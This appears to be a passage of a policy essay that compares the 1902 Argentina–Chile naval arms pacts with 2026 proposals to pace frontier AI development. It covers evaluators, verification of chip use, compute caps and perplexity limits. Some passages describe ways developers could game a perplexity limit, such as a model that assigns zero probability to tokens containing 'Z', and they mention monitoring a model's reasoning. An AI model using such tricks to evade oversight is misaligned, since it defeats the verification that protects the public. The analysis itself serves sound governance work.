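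The approach to London in 1902 began with a private financier, Ernesto Tornquist. His closest counterparts in AI may be the more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building new AI. Tornquist was friends with a president who already wanted to stop buying ships, while the employees were writing to a government that wanted to stay ahead in AI.

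### A judge for the companies, and perhaps for the countries

An arbitrator could decide whether the United States or China had broken a limit, although it could not divide what they are contesting. But neither government is likely to accept binding decisions as Argentina and Chile did. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's ruling for Nicaragua in 1986, and China rejected an arbitral ruling on the South China Sea in 2016. They might more easily accept a panel that established the facts and let them decide how to respond.

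Among American companies, the US government could be the judge. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. It noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require frontier AI developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit evaluators to their offices. The law would also let the government block risky training, and it would set a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

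Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), argues that even 14 days prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving its successor, and gives researchers more time to study the new model.

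The eighteen months' notice in the naval convention gave a rival time to order ships of its own. Amodei's fourteen-day wait would instead give a developer time to discover that its model was unsafe, and fourteen days is not long for that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thinks the driver should stop the car.

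David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, attacked the November plan from the other side. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation for their own benefit. The suspicion is fair, since Amodei runs one of the companies that the law would cover, and large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones. But a wait before using the strongest models would hold back the leaders most, including Anthropic. The charge is a better argument against letting companies write the rules than against having rules at all, and in 1902 the naval convention was written by the governments' negotiators, Terry and Vergara Donoso, rather than by the shipbuilders Armstrong and Vickers.

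Trump has so far preferred voluntary promises, which nobody outside a company can enforce. In late September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### Inspectors in place of surveyors

When Britain marked the border, its captains worked in the disputed valleys alongside representatives of both countries. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would work similarly inside AI companies. They would have nearly the same access as employees, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. He considers this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some. For now, the company could remove them, which a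 bank cannot do with its supervisors.

If such evaluators worked between countries, they would face the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. An inspector who reads a developer's code to check a limit also learns how to build the model, which neither government would willingly show the other.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to verify how a country uses its chips without revealing everything it computes. Yonadav Shavit described one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Governments would track sales of specialised AI chips so that inspectors knew where large numbers of them were. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would give the inspectors a record of the whole training run, and they would repeat a short stretch of it to see whether they got the same result. If a developer had hidden a large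 run, some of its chips would hold fingerprints that matched nothing it had declared.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) set out six largely independent layers of checks. One relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. No single layer has to be perfect, because three independent checks that each missed half of all violations would together miss only one in eight. But Baker and colleagues warned that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

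A neutral country could host the computers that repeat parts of a training run, and tell the two governments only whether the results matched. Switzerland, the reserve arbitrator in the treaty of 1902, is one candidate. Singapore is another. In 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing models, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. But China might not trust the institute, because Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners.

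*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of ASI* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes that such countries do much more, by forming a coalition to watch for attempts to build superintelligence and deter even a superpower with measures such as trade restrictions. A neutral verifier works with both sides' consent, but this coalition might have to act without it, which Britain never tried to do in 1902.

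### Holding and buying

Governments could place chips in custody, as Argentina and Chile did with their unfinished warships. A manufacturer could keep a shipment, or a third country could store it, until both sides asked for its release.

A trained model is much harder to hold in custody. It consists of weights, the numbers a computer adjusts during training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A custodian could encrypt the file and give each government half of the key, but could not be sure the developer had kept no other copy.

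The same problem rules out a sale like those of 1903. Argentina gave up its two cruisers when it sold them to Japan, but a developer that sold a model could keep using it. An outsider could buy chips instead, but a single large data centre can cost more than $10 billion, and few governments would pay that to take one out of a race.

Compensation may matter less for AI, though. Chile could do little with a half-built battleship except sell it, but a company that gave up a training run could use the same chips to run existing models for paying customers. It could also switch the chips back to training later, so somebody would have to keep checking how they were used.

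### How much is too much

Drago and Concha made the "just balance" workable by naming three ships to disarm. An AI agreement could similarly name particular data centres and limit what their owners may train there. The largest are easy to find, since they cover huge sites and use as much electricity as a city. But developers build new data centres and improve their methods quickly, so the list would need constant revision.

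Governments could set a more general limit by capping the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Their agreement would rely on a coalition led by the United States and China, but they concede that neither country yet has the political will to form one.

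*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that regulators like this kind of measure because large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, both of which governments can track. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If developers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then after three years the cap would permit a model that would once have needed eight times as much. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said he preferred perplexity to computing power as a measure because he thought efficiency gains were a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

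Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI favour perplexity too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would move as safeguards improved, so Downes (2026), in a comment on the piece, called the idea a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), whose *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that a single measure of how well models predict text would let developers compare their progress and agree on safety standards.

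A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a text has four tokens, to which a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If a better model assigned the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the product would be 1/32 and the perplexity about 2.4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a floor that developers promised not to go below.

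Pachocki expects major new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. If he means natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. He proposes that developers stop at an agreed level until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

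Companies' perplexity figures can be hard to compare even when they are honest. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the word's probability is still 1/16, but the perplexity per token is 4. An outside party could fix this by testing every model on the same text and measuring perplexity per character.

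Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and satisfies any perplexity floor. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to examine a company's training methods and data to find subtler ones.

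Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. This is a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, and perplexity does not measure the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same perplexity, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that the gap was largely due to reinforcement learning.

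Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this gap using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models of equal perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

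Slowing AI by half would still be a large effect, and Larsen and colleagues support a limit despite its flaws. They want a third party to adjudicate it, which Pachocki did not provide for. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the limit and use them all at once when it ended. After 1902, British designers likewise kept improving battleships while Argentina and Chile bought none, and both countries ordered dreadnoughts when the naval convention expired.

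Perplexity is too easy to get around to be the only limit, so it would work best as one of several triggers, alongside tests of what finished models can do.

### Where the comparison is weakest

No country has the influence with the United States and China that Britain, as main creditor and leading naval power, had with Argentina and Chile. The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and nuclear weapons, so an outsider could do little if either decided to break an agreement. Still, Britain used little pressure in 1902, and the pope had almost none to use in 1978. Argentina and Chile did trust him, and it is hard to name anyone the United States and China trust in that way today.

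Progress in AI is also less visible than a naval programme. Foreign diplomats could watch a battleship being built, but a developer can make a model much more capable by changing the training method, in a data centre that already serves customers. The building and its electricity bill may look the same from outside. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this lowers the chance that a rival detects cheating before it succeeds, so an agreement without inspectors would be much riskier than the 1902 agreement.

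Newcomers could be a greater problem too. Brazil had to pay for its dreadnoughts and wait for Armstrong to build them. A country outside an AI agreement could start from a published or stolen model and spend its money on improving it. If the United States and China limited only themselves, they would need to guard their models' weights closely and decide what to do about developers who publish theirs.

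### A few chip makers in place of a few shipyards

A newcomer to AI still needs chips, just as Brazil still needed a shipyard. The comparison is strong here because even fewer companies can make the best AI chips than could build a battleship in 1902. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the special memory these chips use. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Argentina and Chile were buying large warships from three yards in two countries, but yards in Germany, France or the United States could have built the ships instead.

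The governments of these suppliers could help enforce an AI agreement, as the builders' promises helped enforce the king's custody of the warships. They could require chip makers to record every buyer, build monitoring features into the chips and hold back deliveries that would break an agreed limit. Each government could do this without anyone's permission because it can already regulate companies on its own territory.

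But most of these governments are American allies or depend on the United States for their defence. China would see a system that restricted only its own purchases as another form of export control. To win China's consent, the suppliers would also have to hold back chips from American companies, which are Nvidia's largest customers. Britain would have given up much less by refusing Brazil's order for dreadnoughts, and it still let Armstrong build them.

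The suppliers also cannot recall the millions of chips they have already sold, and their control over new ones may not last. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories make with older equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells. The Chinese government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.
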